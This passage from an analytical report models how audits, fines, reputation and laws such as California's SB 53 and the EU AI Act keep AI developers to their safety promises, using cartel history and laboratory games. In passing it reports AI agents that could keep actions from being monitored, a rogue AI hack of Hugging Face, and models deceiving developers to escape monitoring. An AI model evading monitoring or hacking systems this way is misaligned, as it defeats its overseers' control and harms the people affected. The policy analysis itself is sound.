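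| A proven breach | Customers leave for the agreed time and may then return in full | Trust is lost until there is reason to think that the company has changed |
| New leaders take over | Nothing changes | Customers start again with a fresh estimate |
| A breach of one promise | Customers may punish only that promise | Trust in the company's other promises falls too |

The public argument about AI developers is mostly about what type they are. Olson traces distrust of the companies to their motives, including money from share listings and a wish to shape regulation, and to their ties with the organisations that evaluate them. In a pure trigger model, none of this would need discussing, because everyone already assumes that the developer is self-interested. Critics who say that Anthropic is not a safe AI company are also making a claim about its type, as are employees who join a laboratory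 because they believe in its mission.

But the type model is too simple in one respect. In these theories, a committed developer follows the same rule forever, so an audience that took Anthropic's pledge to pause literally should have concluded in February that the company was not committed. Some observers instead treated the change as honest, so they must have had a looser idea of commitment. A company also contains people with different motives, who can gain or lose influence without any announcement. Believing that someone is sincere is not always enough, either. According to Olson, the investor Gavin Baker thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but Baker didn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence".

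The trigger model better fits audiences with fixed rules, such as regulators, which can respond to a breach without deciding what kind of company committed it. It fits ordinary customers poorly, because they have no agreed date on which to return. A study could settle which model fits customers by comparing how many leave companies with good and bad records after an incident, and whether those who leave return as time passes or only after new evidence. No study cited here has done this.

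The difference matters to a developer that is trying to recover its reputation. Suppose customers are 50 per cent sure that it is committed, and it announces new safeguards. If 90 per cent of committed developers and 60 per cent of opportunists would make that announcement, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent. If an outsider confirmed that the safeguards worked, and 90 per cent of committed developers but only 20 per cent of opportunists could pass that check, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security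 overhaul* (2026).

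## Audits, legal duties and fines

METR and Redwood Research had no power to make OpenAI prove that its repairs worked, because an invited evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. A government can demand records, set deadlines and collect fines. In the model's terms, audits raise q, the chance that a breach sets off an alarm. Clearer definitions of compliance lower p, the chance that a careful developer sets one off. Reporting duties shorten the detection lag, and a fine can replace the loss of trust as the penalty. The table shows the running example with one of these changes made at a time.

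| What changes | Developer's best average payoff | Lowest monthly δ that works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (p = 0.10, q = 0.30) | 8 | 0.71 |
| Audits raise q to 0.50 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Clearer definitions lower p to 0.05 | 9.2 | 0.63 |
| Reporting duties cut a three-month lag to one month | 8 | 0.85, down from 0.92 |
| A fine of 20 replaces the loss of trust | 8, and the public receives 2 | Any, if the developer pays at once |

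### Why a fine wastes less

Let F be the fine a developer pays after an alarm. A breach raises the chance of paying it from p to q, so compliance is the better choice if

**(q − p)F ≥ g.**

In the running example, F must be at least 4/0.20 = 20, or two months' worth of trust. With a fine of 20, a careful developer pays 2 a month on average, the same amount it loses when customers punish it by leaving. When customers leave, nobody receives that money, and the promise lapses until they return. With a fine, the money goes to the treasury or to the victims, customers keep using the product, and the promise stays in force all the time instead of 80 per cent of the time.

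Fines also avoid two weaknesses of punishment by customers. Customers don't have to agree on when to leave a developer, and they have no reason to end the punishment early, because they lose nothing when the developer is fined.

Weak evidence is still a problem. If p = 0.10 and q = 0.13, the fine must be about 133, so a careful developer pays 13.3 a month on average for trust worth 10. It would do better to promise nothing. The state could solve this by giving every developer 13.3 a month whatever its record, perhaps through a lower licence fee. This payment wouldn't weaken deterrence, because a developer would get it whether or not it kept its promise.

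All this assumes that the state fines the right company. If it confuses two developers a quarter of the time, a breach raises the guilty developer's chance of a fine by 0.15 instead of 0.20, and the fine has to rise from 20 to about 27. Fines for rare disasters would have to be much larger. With the earlier probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, F would have to be 2,000, or 200 months of the value of trust, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Fines therefore work better for a missing report or a disabled monitor than for the disaster itself.

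A fine too small to deter a breach on its own can still reduce the loss of trust needed to deter it. With F = 5, the fine offsets 1 of the 4 that a developer gains from a breach, so the required loss from withdrawn trust falls from 2 to 1.5 a month.

### What SB 53 can enforce

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must follow their own frameworks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

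The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the failures that can bring a penalty: not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a company hacked by an escaped model could not.

Figures for OpenAI's current revenue are press estimates. The Business Times put the annual rate above $40 billion in August 2026. In late September Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about that figure. Even at the lower estimate, OpenAI takes in $1 million every 13 minutes, while the smallest company that the act counts as a large developer needs about 18 hours to do so.

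If a breach raises the chance of a fine by 0.20, a maximum fine of $1 million deters only breaches worth up to $200,000 to the developer. OpenAI's review of old agent records costs more than that in half a day. If skipping a test let a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue release a model a month early, and this added just 1 per cent to one month's revenue, the developer would gain about $33 million. The fine would have to be about $167 million to deter this.

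Prosecutors could seek penalties for more than one violation. If California proved 80 violations and won the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $80 million, still less than a day's revenue at the lower estimate.

The act may be meant less to deter breaches than to gather evidence for later policy, which is how *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes it. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check them. California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One of the Carnegie report's contributors has since joined the state office that receives those incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

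The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), such an incident generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. It can also involve a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

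California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both, calls the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked in August for stronger rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

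The 15-day limit also starts when the developer discovers an incident. If such a limit had applied to the Australian Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August instead of 10 September, but the limit would not have shortened the weeks before its security team recorded the case. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so they help the state learn of incidents sooner, but not customers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

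Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 yet, although the Midas Project alleges three breaches by OpenAI. California's November suit is instead based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful conduct, so SB 53 could still matter to the case.

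California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on how a court counts violations. With two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 for 80 violations, or $5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers.

California also requires developers to surrender the profit from a breach, but in the model this penalty is too weak. A developer that repays the profit, g, only when it is caught still gains on average. If the probability of a penalty is 0.10 when a developer keeps its promise and 0.30 when it breaks it, the payment must be five times g to deter a breach.

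The most useful remedy might be a court order. California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would replace OpenAI's wording of its commitments with a judge's, and the judge could demand proof of compliance. No court has ruled on the claims so far.

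### Surprise visits and yearly audits

An audit raises q only if the developer expects it to find the breach, which depends partly on when the auditor comes. Varas and colleagues model a firm that profits from a good reputation and an inspector whose visits reveal the current quality of its work. Effort improves quality gradually, and quality can slip by itself. If T is the time until the next visit, the firm makes an effort as long as

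**E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ κ.**

Here r is the interest rate, λ is the rate at which current quality is replaced by new quality, and E is the average over possible inspection dates. The left side is the value today of having good quality when the inspector arrives. The right side, κ, is the cost of effort divided by the reward effort would earn if the inspector came immediately.

Suppose r + λ is 0.5 a month and κ is 0.5. If visits are scheduled, the firm's incentive to make an effort is weakest just after a visit, because the next one is furthest away. Visits can therefore be at most 1.4 months apart, which takes almost nine a year. Just before each visit, the incentive is much stronger than it needs to be. If a visit is equally likely every day, the incentive stays constant, and an average of six visits a year is enough.

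An inspector who also wants information has a reason to space visits out, since little will have changed a few days after the last one. The best policy can then combine a fixed gap with random timing. For example, the inspector might leave a firm alone for three weeks, then visit immediately with a probability of about 40 per cent, and otherwise visit at a random time, on average two months after that. This schedule averages about six and a half visits a year.

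An annual audit looks poor by this standard. With the same numbers, it would motivate a developer to comply only in the last six weeks before the auditor came, a pattern Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". An auditor who reads the whole year's logs does better, because the logs still show in December that a monitor was off in February. But when new releases make breaches moot after six months on average, a developer with g = 4 complies only if the audience learns of a breach within about seven months. A yearly audit would come too late for a breach that began in the first five months.

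With only half a dozen AI developers to inspect, it would be hard to tell whether the dates of surprise visits were random, whereas an inspector with hundreds of firms can show that it visits a fixed share of them each month. Varas and colleagues leave fines out of their model, but they expect that direct financial incentives would favour scheduled reviews, since firms would then need less motivation from the visits themselves. In other industries, American aviation rules require airliners to have certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene inspectors usually come unannounced.

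Solan and Zhao (2021) observe that agencies often lack the staff to watch everyone, which makes some violations unavoidable. Their paper, *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints*, studies how an inspector can minimise violations by using firms' past behaviour to decide whom to watch.

### Rules beyond SB 53

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Rule or case | Status | Main effect in the model |
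|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Shorter lag and more disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with annual audits from 2028 | Higher q |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Higher q and a large fine |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Higher q, if outside auditors publish what they find |
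| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Confirmed on 30 September, no finding | Possible action over misleading claims |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November, no ruling | Fines, surrendered profits and ordered safeguards |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds the strongest check, but it does not start until 2028. At OpenAI's recent pace of one major release every two months, the company would release about seven more before then.

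The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. It lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models itself, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the limit is $1.2 billion. If a breach raised the chance of the maximum fine by 0.20, the threat would deter breaches that gain the company up to $240 million, compared with $200,000 under SB 53. But the Commission might not impose the maximum, and a company will discount the threat until it has seen the Commission act.

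The White House accord has no penalty for breaking it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump, agreeing to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord's effect depends on who sees the auditor's findings, since customers will be no better informed if only the board sees them.

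The FTC confirmed a day later that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa 2026), a consultant's article, explains that safety claims could matter because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, including material statements likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If it tells business customers that its agents run in isolated environments, it may have to show what it knew at the time. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, but the FTC must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

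The agency hasn't said which products or legal theory it is pursuing. It plans to ask METR for information, which could make an evaluator's private findings matter legally even if customers never see them. The request could also make developers warier of inviting evaluators.

The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users. Those cases test a company's liability for its product more than its promises to contain models in development. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with its laws. Such laws may not last, because Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state rules on AI safety. A developer that expects a law to disappear before anyone enforces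 it will discount the fine, just as it discounts a breach that customers will soon forget.

### Law as a backstop, and as a reason to promise less

The case for legal duties is that the people harmed are often not the developer's customers, so losing customers' trust may hurt the developer far less than the breach hurts others. California also concluded, in the act's opening findings, that voluntary frameworks had not led every developer to report consistently and sufficiently. Reputation can't solve that problem if customers don't know what a company has left unreported.

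The main argument against legally binding companies to their own promises is that they will make weaker ones. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's thin framework for SB 53 and OpenAI's loosely worded risk tiers are consistent with this argument but don't prove it.

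In the model, the effect should be large when a fine comes on top of the full loss of trust. A developer with firm wording then earns only 6, compared with 8 when alarms bring only a loss of trust or only a fine. With both penalties, a developer that would keep its promise anyway gains from vague wording if more than 60 per cent of customers believe vague promises, instead of 80 per cent. For one that plans to cheat, the threshold falls from 57 to 43 per cent.

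SB 53's penalty is too small to have much effect on whether developers word their promises firmly or vaguely. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, firm wording would cost a careful developer at most $100,000 in expected fines per period. Lawyers probably worry more about investigations and private messages becoming public in court. A fine large enough to deter a serious breach would also give developers more reason to be vague.

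Lawmakers can avoid much of this trade-off by imposing duties that apply however little a developer has promised, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, audits of logs and a ban on false statements. The ban may also cover the voluntary documents where companies have moved their more detailed promises. If a developer claims to monitor all its agents and doesn't, the claim is false wherever it appears. A promise about the future is harder to prosecute, because a company that changes its mind may have meant the promise when it made it.

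The state could also set minimum precautions. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including security of model weights and internal use, but leaves the standards to the developer. To set them itself, California would have to decide which tests and safeguards are good enough. Anthropic cited the difficulty of knowing that in advance as a reason for dropping its own pledge to pause.

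## Evidence from cartels, laboratory games and models of an AI race

The case for audits and fines, like the rest of the theory, assumes that people respond to noisy signals roughly as the calculations predict. Economists have tested parts of this assumption on old cartels and on students playing games for money. Nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers, so how far the theory applies to them is partly a matter of judgement.

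### Price wars on the railways

The best-known test uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of three to five railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official rate every week and had people count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago, according to an MIT lecture by the economist Glenn Ellison. Each railway therefore knew how much its rivals carried, but not whether they were secretly undercutting the official rate. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms see the price but not each other's output.

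Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for switches between cooperation and price wars in 328 weeks of data on a rail cartel, from January 1880 to April 1886. High prices can reflect strong demand or high costs as well as cooperation, so he estimated demand and pricing together. The Great Lakes froze every winter, which helped him separate these effects because it stopped competing ships and raised demand for rail without changing how the cartel behaved. Porter rejected the hypothesis that demand and costs alone explained the prices. Mariuzzo and Walsh, in *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data*, repeated his analysis and found that prices were a little over 40 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars.

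Estimates of how long the cartel spent in price wars differ. Porter's estimates imply 82 weeks, a quarter of the total. The trade press reported 125, and a Senate report of 1893 implies 77, according to Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*. For 1885 alone, the press reported 40 weeks of war and Porter's method found 26. His method also depends on an assumption about the distribution of the random shocks. Ellison points out that without this assumption, the same data would fit a single way of pricing with unusually distributed shocks.

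The railways thus cooperated in 62 to 77 per cent of weeks. In the running example, a developer whose customers stay away for four months after each alarm keeps its promise about 71 per cent of the time. The similarity is a coincidence, since the example's probabilities are invented, but the railway cartel did survive for years despite spending roughly a quarter or more of its time in punishment.

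It is less certain that these were the price wars Green and Porter described, which start when demand falls unexpectedly, although nobody has cheated. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared their theory with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which cooperation is hardest when demand is high today and about to fall, because cheating is then most profitable. He found some support for Green and Porter, because unexpected demand shocks did set off price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh found the same when they measured the shocks by errors in the market's forecasts of New York grain prices.

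But a railway that secretly discounted should have carried an unusually large share of the grain, and its rivals could see the shares. Ellison tested four such signals and found little evidence that any of them set off a price war. Perhaps no railway cheated enough to shift the shares, or perhaps the railways weren't policing each other as the theory assumes, and bad news simply made their agreement harder to keep. The railways also had arrangements for payments between members that carried more or less than their allotted tonnage, as the lysine makers did a century later. In theory, these payments should have made most price wars unnecessary.

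Berry and Briggs tested which of two models better fit the railways' agreement. In Green and Porter's model, a price war lasts a fixed number of weeks, so the chance of peace next week depends on how long the war has already lasted. In the agreements that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti described, that chance depends only on whether there is a war now. Berry and Briggs concluded that the railways were more likely to have had this second type of agreement.

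The price wars have other possible explanations. They were more frequent in the later years, after a new competitor entered in 1883. *The JEC Revisited* attributes part of the instability to debt. A cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period, and a small change to the standard model makes indebted firms less likely to keep an agreement. Evidence about motives is firmer for the bromine industry because its cartel's records survive. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses these records to show that bromine producers fought price wars between 1885 and 1914 to support their agreement, and that imperfect monitoring caused some of those wars.

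The railway cartel's cooperative rates seem to have been lower than a monopolist would have charged. Ellison explains that a well-run cartel would choose this because a small cut from the monopoly price loses almost no profit but makes cheating less tempting. Similarly, an audience may get more compliance from a promise slightly less demanding than the one it would ideally like, although a small concession on dangerous models could do more harm than one on grain rates.

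### Games in the laboratory

Unlike historical studies of cartels, laboratory experiments can vary how noisy the signals are. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette (2009) had pairs of students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they saw only a noisy public signal of each other's choices. Cooperation fell as the signal got noisier, which Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe as significant support for the theory. The size of the effect fits the theory less well, because students earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than it when there was a lot. The formula π − g/(ℓ − 1) gives the maximum payoff only for players who care solely about their own payoffs, and some students evidently cooperated without needing a threat.

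Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) studied which strategies people use when mistakes happen. In their noisiest games, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and the game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Where cooperation was possible in theory, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they let a first breach pass, and many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperating after a short punishment.

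Leniency can make cooperation last longer. If two players always mean to cooperate, at least one choice is still reversed in about 23 per cent of rounds. Players who end cooperation at the first apparent breach would do so after about four rounds on average. If they wait for two rounds in a row with an apparent breach, cooperation would last about 22 rounds, while the average game lasts eight.

Leniency also weakens the threat. Suppose customers in the running example leave a developer for good only after alarms in two consecutive months. After a quiet month, a single breach raises the chance of an alarm by 0.20, but a second alarm then follows with a probability of only 0.10. The breach therefore adds 0.02 to the chance of losing the customers. With δ = 0.9, this lowers the developer's expected payoff by at most 1.6, which is less than the 4 it gains from the breach. Students who forgave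 a first offence did well against other students, but a company with lawyers and analysts would be better than students at finding breaches that leniency makes profitable.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in games with the same payoffs. Students sustained cooperation in all three settings. Under noisy monitoring they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which offset some of the damage from the noise. This is more encouraging than the theory of private signals, in which testers A and B each ignore an alarm because neither knows whether the other saw it. But each student had one partner and a direct stake in that partner's choice, so the experiment is closer to two rival developers than to a large crowd of customers.

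Bigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on reaction speed. Faster reactions help players cooperate when they can see everything. In a 60-second Prisoner's Dilemma run by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, the median cooperation rate reached 90 per cent when players could adjust almost continuously, and was close to zero when they could adjust only once. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem implies that very fast reactions destroy cooperation when monitoring is noisy.

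Bigoni and colleagues tested this at Tilburg University in 2009 with 96 students, who played as pairs of competing firms. Each firm produced three or four units per period. Both firms saw the price, which was 12 minus their total output plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. If both produced three units, each expected a profit of 2. If one produced four and the other three, the first expected 4 and the second −1. If both produced four, each expected zero. Depending on the session, students could change their output every period, every second period or every third period. The researchers chose payoffs that made cooperation an equilibrium only when students could change output every second period.

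| How often firms could change output | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Average cooperation rate | Trend over seven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | No | 25 per cent | Falling |
| Every 2 periods | Yes | 25 per cent | No significant change |
| Every 3 periods | No | 21 per cent | Falling |

Average cooperation did not differ significantly between the groups, but experience affected them differently. In the first game, students who could react every period cooperated most. Based on the estimated trend in opening choices, they started about 24 percentage points ahead of the two-period group and were about 6 points behind by the seventh game. In the last games, the two-period group cooperated most, though its lead over the fastest group was not statistically significant.

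The theory requires students to respond to small differences in incentives. Based on the experiment's payoffs, the best available punishment exceeds the gain from cheating by only about 1 per cent with two-period reactions. It falls short by about half a per cent with one-period reactions and about 6 per cent with three-period reactions. Unsurprisingly, the clearest difference was between the two-period and three-period groups. The experiment modestly supports the idea that reacting too quickly to noisy signals is harmful, and suggests that people learn this only after experiencing the harm several times.

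### Models of an AI race

Researchers who build formal models of AI development have mostly studied the temptation to cut corners and paid little attention to detection. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that race to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. They find that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to hurry. A safety promise depends instead on information about precautions, which teams in the model cannot act on because the race happens only once and nobody can punish a breach afterwards.

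*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and sanctions to a model in which two developers race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost of 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. At these speeds, the two developers do better together by being safe if the risk of disaster is above one third. But developers who copy whoever is most successful drift towards unsafe conduct unless the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Sanctions would be useful when the risk is between those two figures.

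Before the race, each developer may promise to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer slows it down, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A developer that openly declines to promise faces no sanction for being unsafe. In simulations, most developers declined and raced when the risk was low. At intermediate risk, most promised, complied and punished developers that broke their promise. When the risk was high, most were safe without promising. Making sanctions depend on a promise avoided the over-regulation that Han and colleagues found when every unsafe developer was punished.

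Their "collectively preferred" outcome is based only on the racing developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, caution would be worthwhile even at a much lower risk of disaster.

Sanctions in this model always reach the developer that broke its promise and never one that kept it. The result changes quickly without that assumption. For example, an institution might cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 in each round it catches the cheat, while a safe developer moves at 1. A cheat caught in fewer than half the rounds then moves faster on average than its honest rival and reaches the prize first, although it still runs the risk of disaster.

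False alarms make this worse. With the usual alarm probabilities of 0.10 for the safe developer and 0.30 for the cheat, their average speeds fall to 0.9 and 1.2. To cancel the cheat's advantage, each alarm would have to reduce speed by a total of 2.5. That is more than either developer's speed in a single round, so the slowdown would have to last for several rounds. A fine has to meet the same condition.

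Punishment by a rival needs even better detection. If each sanction slows the rival by 0.3 of its own speed, the rival must catch the cheat in more than 71 per cent of rounds to stay ahead. If a sanction slows both equally, the cheat stays ahead however often it is caught. This helps explain why developers that promise and then cheat survive in the simulations when punishment is inefficient. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead. That would slow the rival less, but its reliability would depend on the evidence the public receives.

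### What carries over to AI developers

Five differences matter most in applying these results. The relevant theoretical limits are the best average payoff, π − g/(ℓ − 1), and the patience needed to reach it.

Because there are only a few leading developers, the theory underestimates how well rivals can cooperate. The earlier calculation, in which five companies could sustain no cooperation, assumed that the public could not tell them apart. In practice, investigators have traced several of this year's incidents to a particular company, and the heads of a handful of companies can meet, as the railways did. The theory is too hopeful about the game of trust, however, because a customer who leaves one leading developer has only a few others to go to and may doubt them just as much.

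Larger stakes make cooperation harder only if they raise g relative to π. If both grow a thousandfold, the lowest useful ℓ and the lowest workable δ stay the same. But a race for a lasting lead raises g more than it raises the ordinary value of being trusted. With π = 10 and g = 30, cooperation needs an ℓ above 4 instead of 1.4, so an alarm that is three times as likely after a breach can no longer sustain cooperation. A bound calculated from ordinary commercial gains therefore overstates how much cooperation is possible when a breach might win the race. The experiments don't show how people behave at that scale, since students at Tilburg earned an average of 17 euros.

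The bound overstates how much cooperation a developer's audiences can sustain, because its customers, staff, investors and regulators see different things and have never agreed on a response. The railways had Fink, who set the rate and circulated the tonnage. Students in the laboratory had only one partner, who saw the same signal as they did under public monitoring. The students' willingness to cooperate under private signals weakens this conclusion only for small groups.

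In repeated-game theory, the same players face the same payoffs and signals every period. AI models, safeguards and rules all change within months, so p and q do too, and an audience has little time to learn what an alarm means. The Tilburg students needed several games with fixed rules before their behaviour began to resemble the theory's predictions, and their early cooperation was highest in one of the settings where, in theory, none could be sustained. The bound therefore understates cooperation in the first years of a promise and overstates it later, once developers have learned how little they lose by a breach. So the fact that a promise has held for a while under weak monitoring is poor evidence that it will continue to hold.

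**Harms that may be irreversible.** The bound is too optimistic when harms may be irreversible, because it measures how much of the time a promise is kept, and a single breach may be enough to cause a catastrophe. With the earlier disaster probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 a month, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 11 per cent if the developer always complies and 30 per cent if it always breaches. If it complies 71 per cent of the time, as in the example with four-month punishments, the chance is about 17 per cent. This removes most of the avoidable risk, but later punishment cannot make up for the rest. Fear of disaster adds little deterrence, because breaching for a month makes a disaster only slightly more likely.

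### What a direct test would need

No study cited here links the dates of developers' breaches to when customers, investors or staff reacted. The eleven events in the earlier table have dates for the conduct and for the disclosure, but most came to light because something went wrong. Porter's data covered every week, including the quiet ones. A study of AI developers would similarly need regular data on customers' monthly spending at each company, cancelled contracts, resignations and regulators' actions, whether or not there was any news. Anthropic's share price has also provided a daily measure of investors' reactions since November 2026, though it reflects everything else investors care about too.

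It is harder to date breaches that nobody noticed. Embedded evaluators could do this for some promises, for instance by recording each day on which a promised monitor was off. A researcher could then compare alarms in months of known compliance with alarms in months of known breach. If the monthly probability of an alarm were 0.10 under compliance and 0.30 under breach, the researcher would need about 60 months of each kind for a four in five chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Five developers could supply that within a few years if they were in breach about half the time. If the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.13, the researcher would need nearly 1,800 months of each, and the models, the safeguards and probably some of the companies would change long before the researcher could collect that much data.
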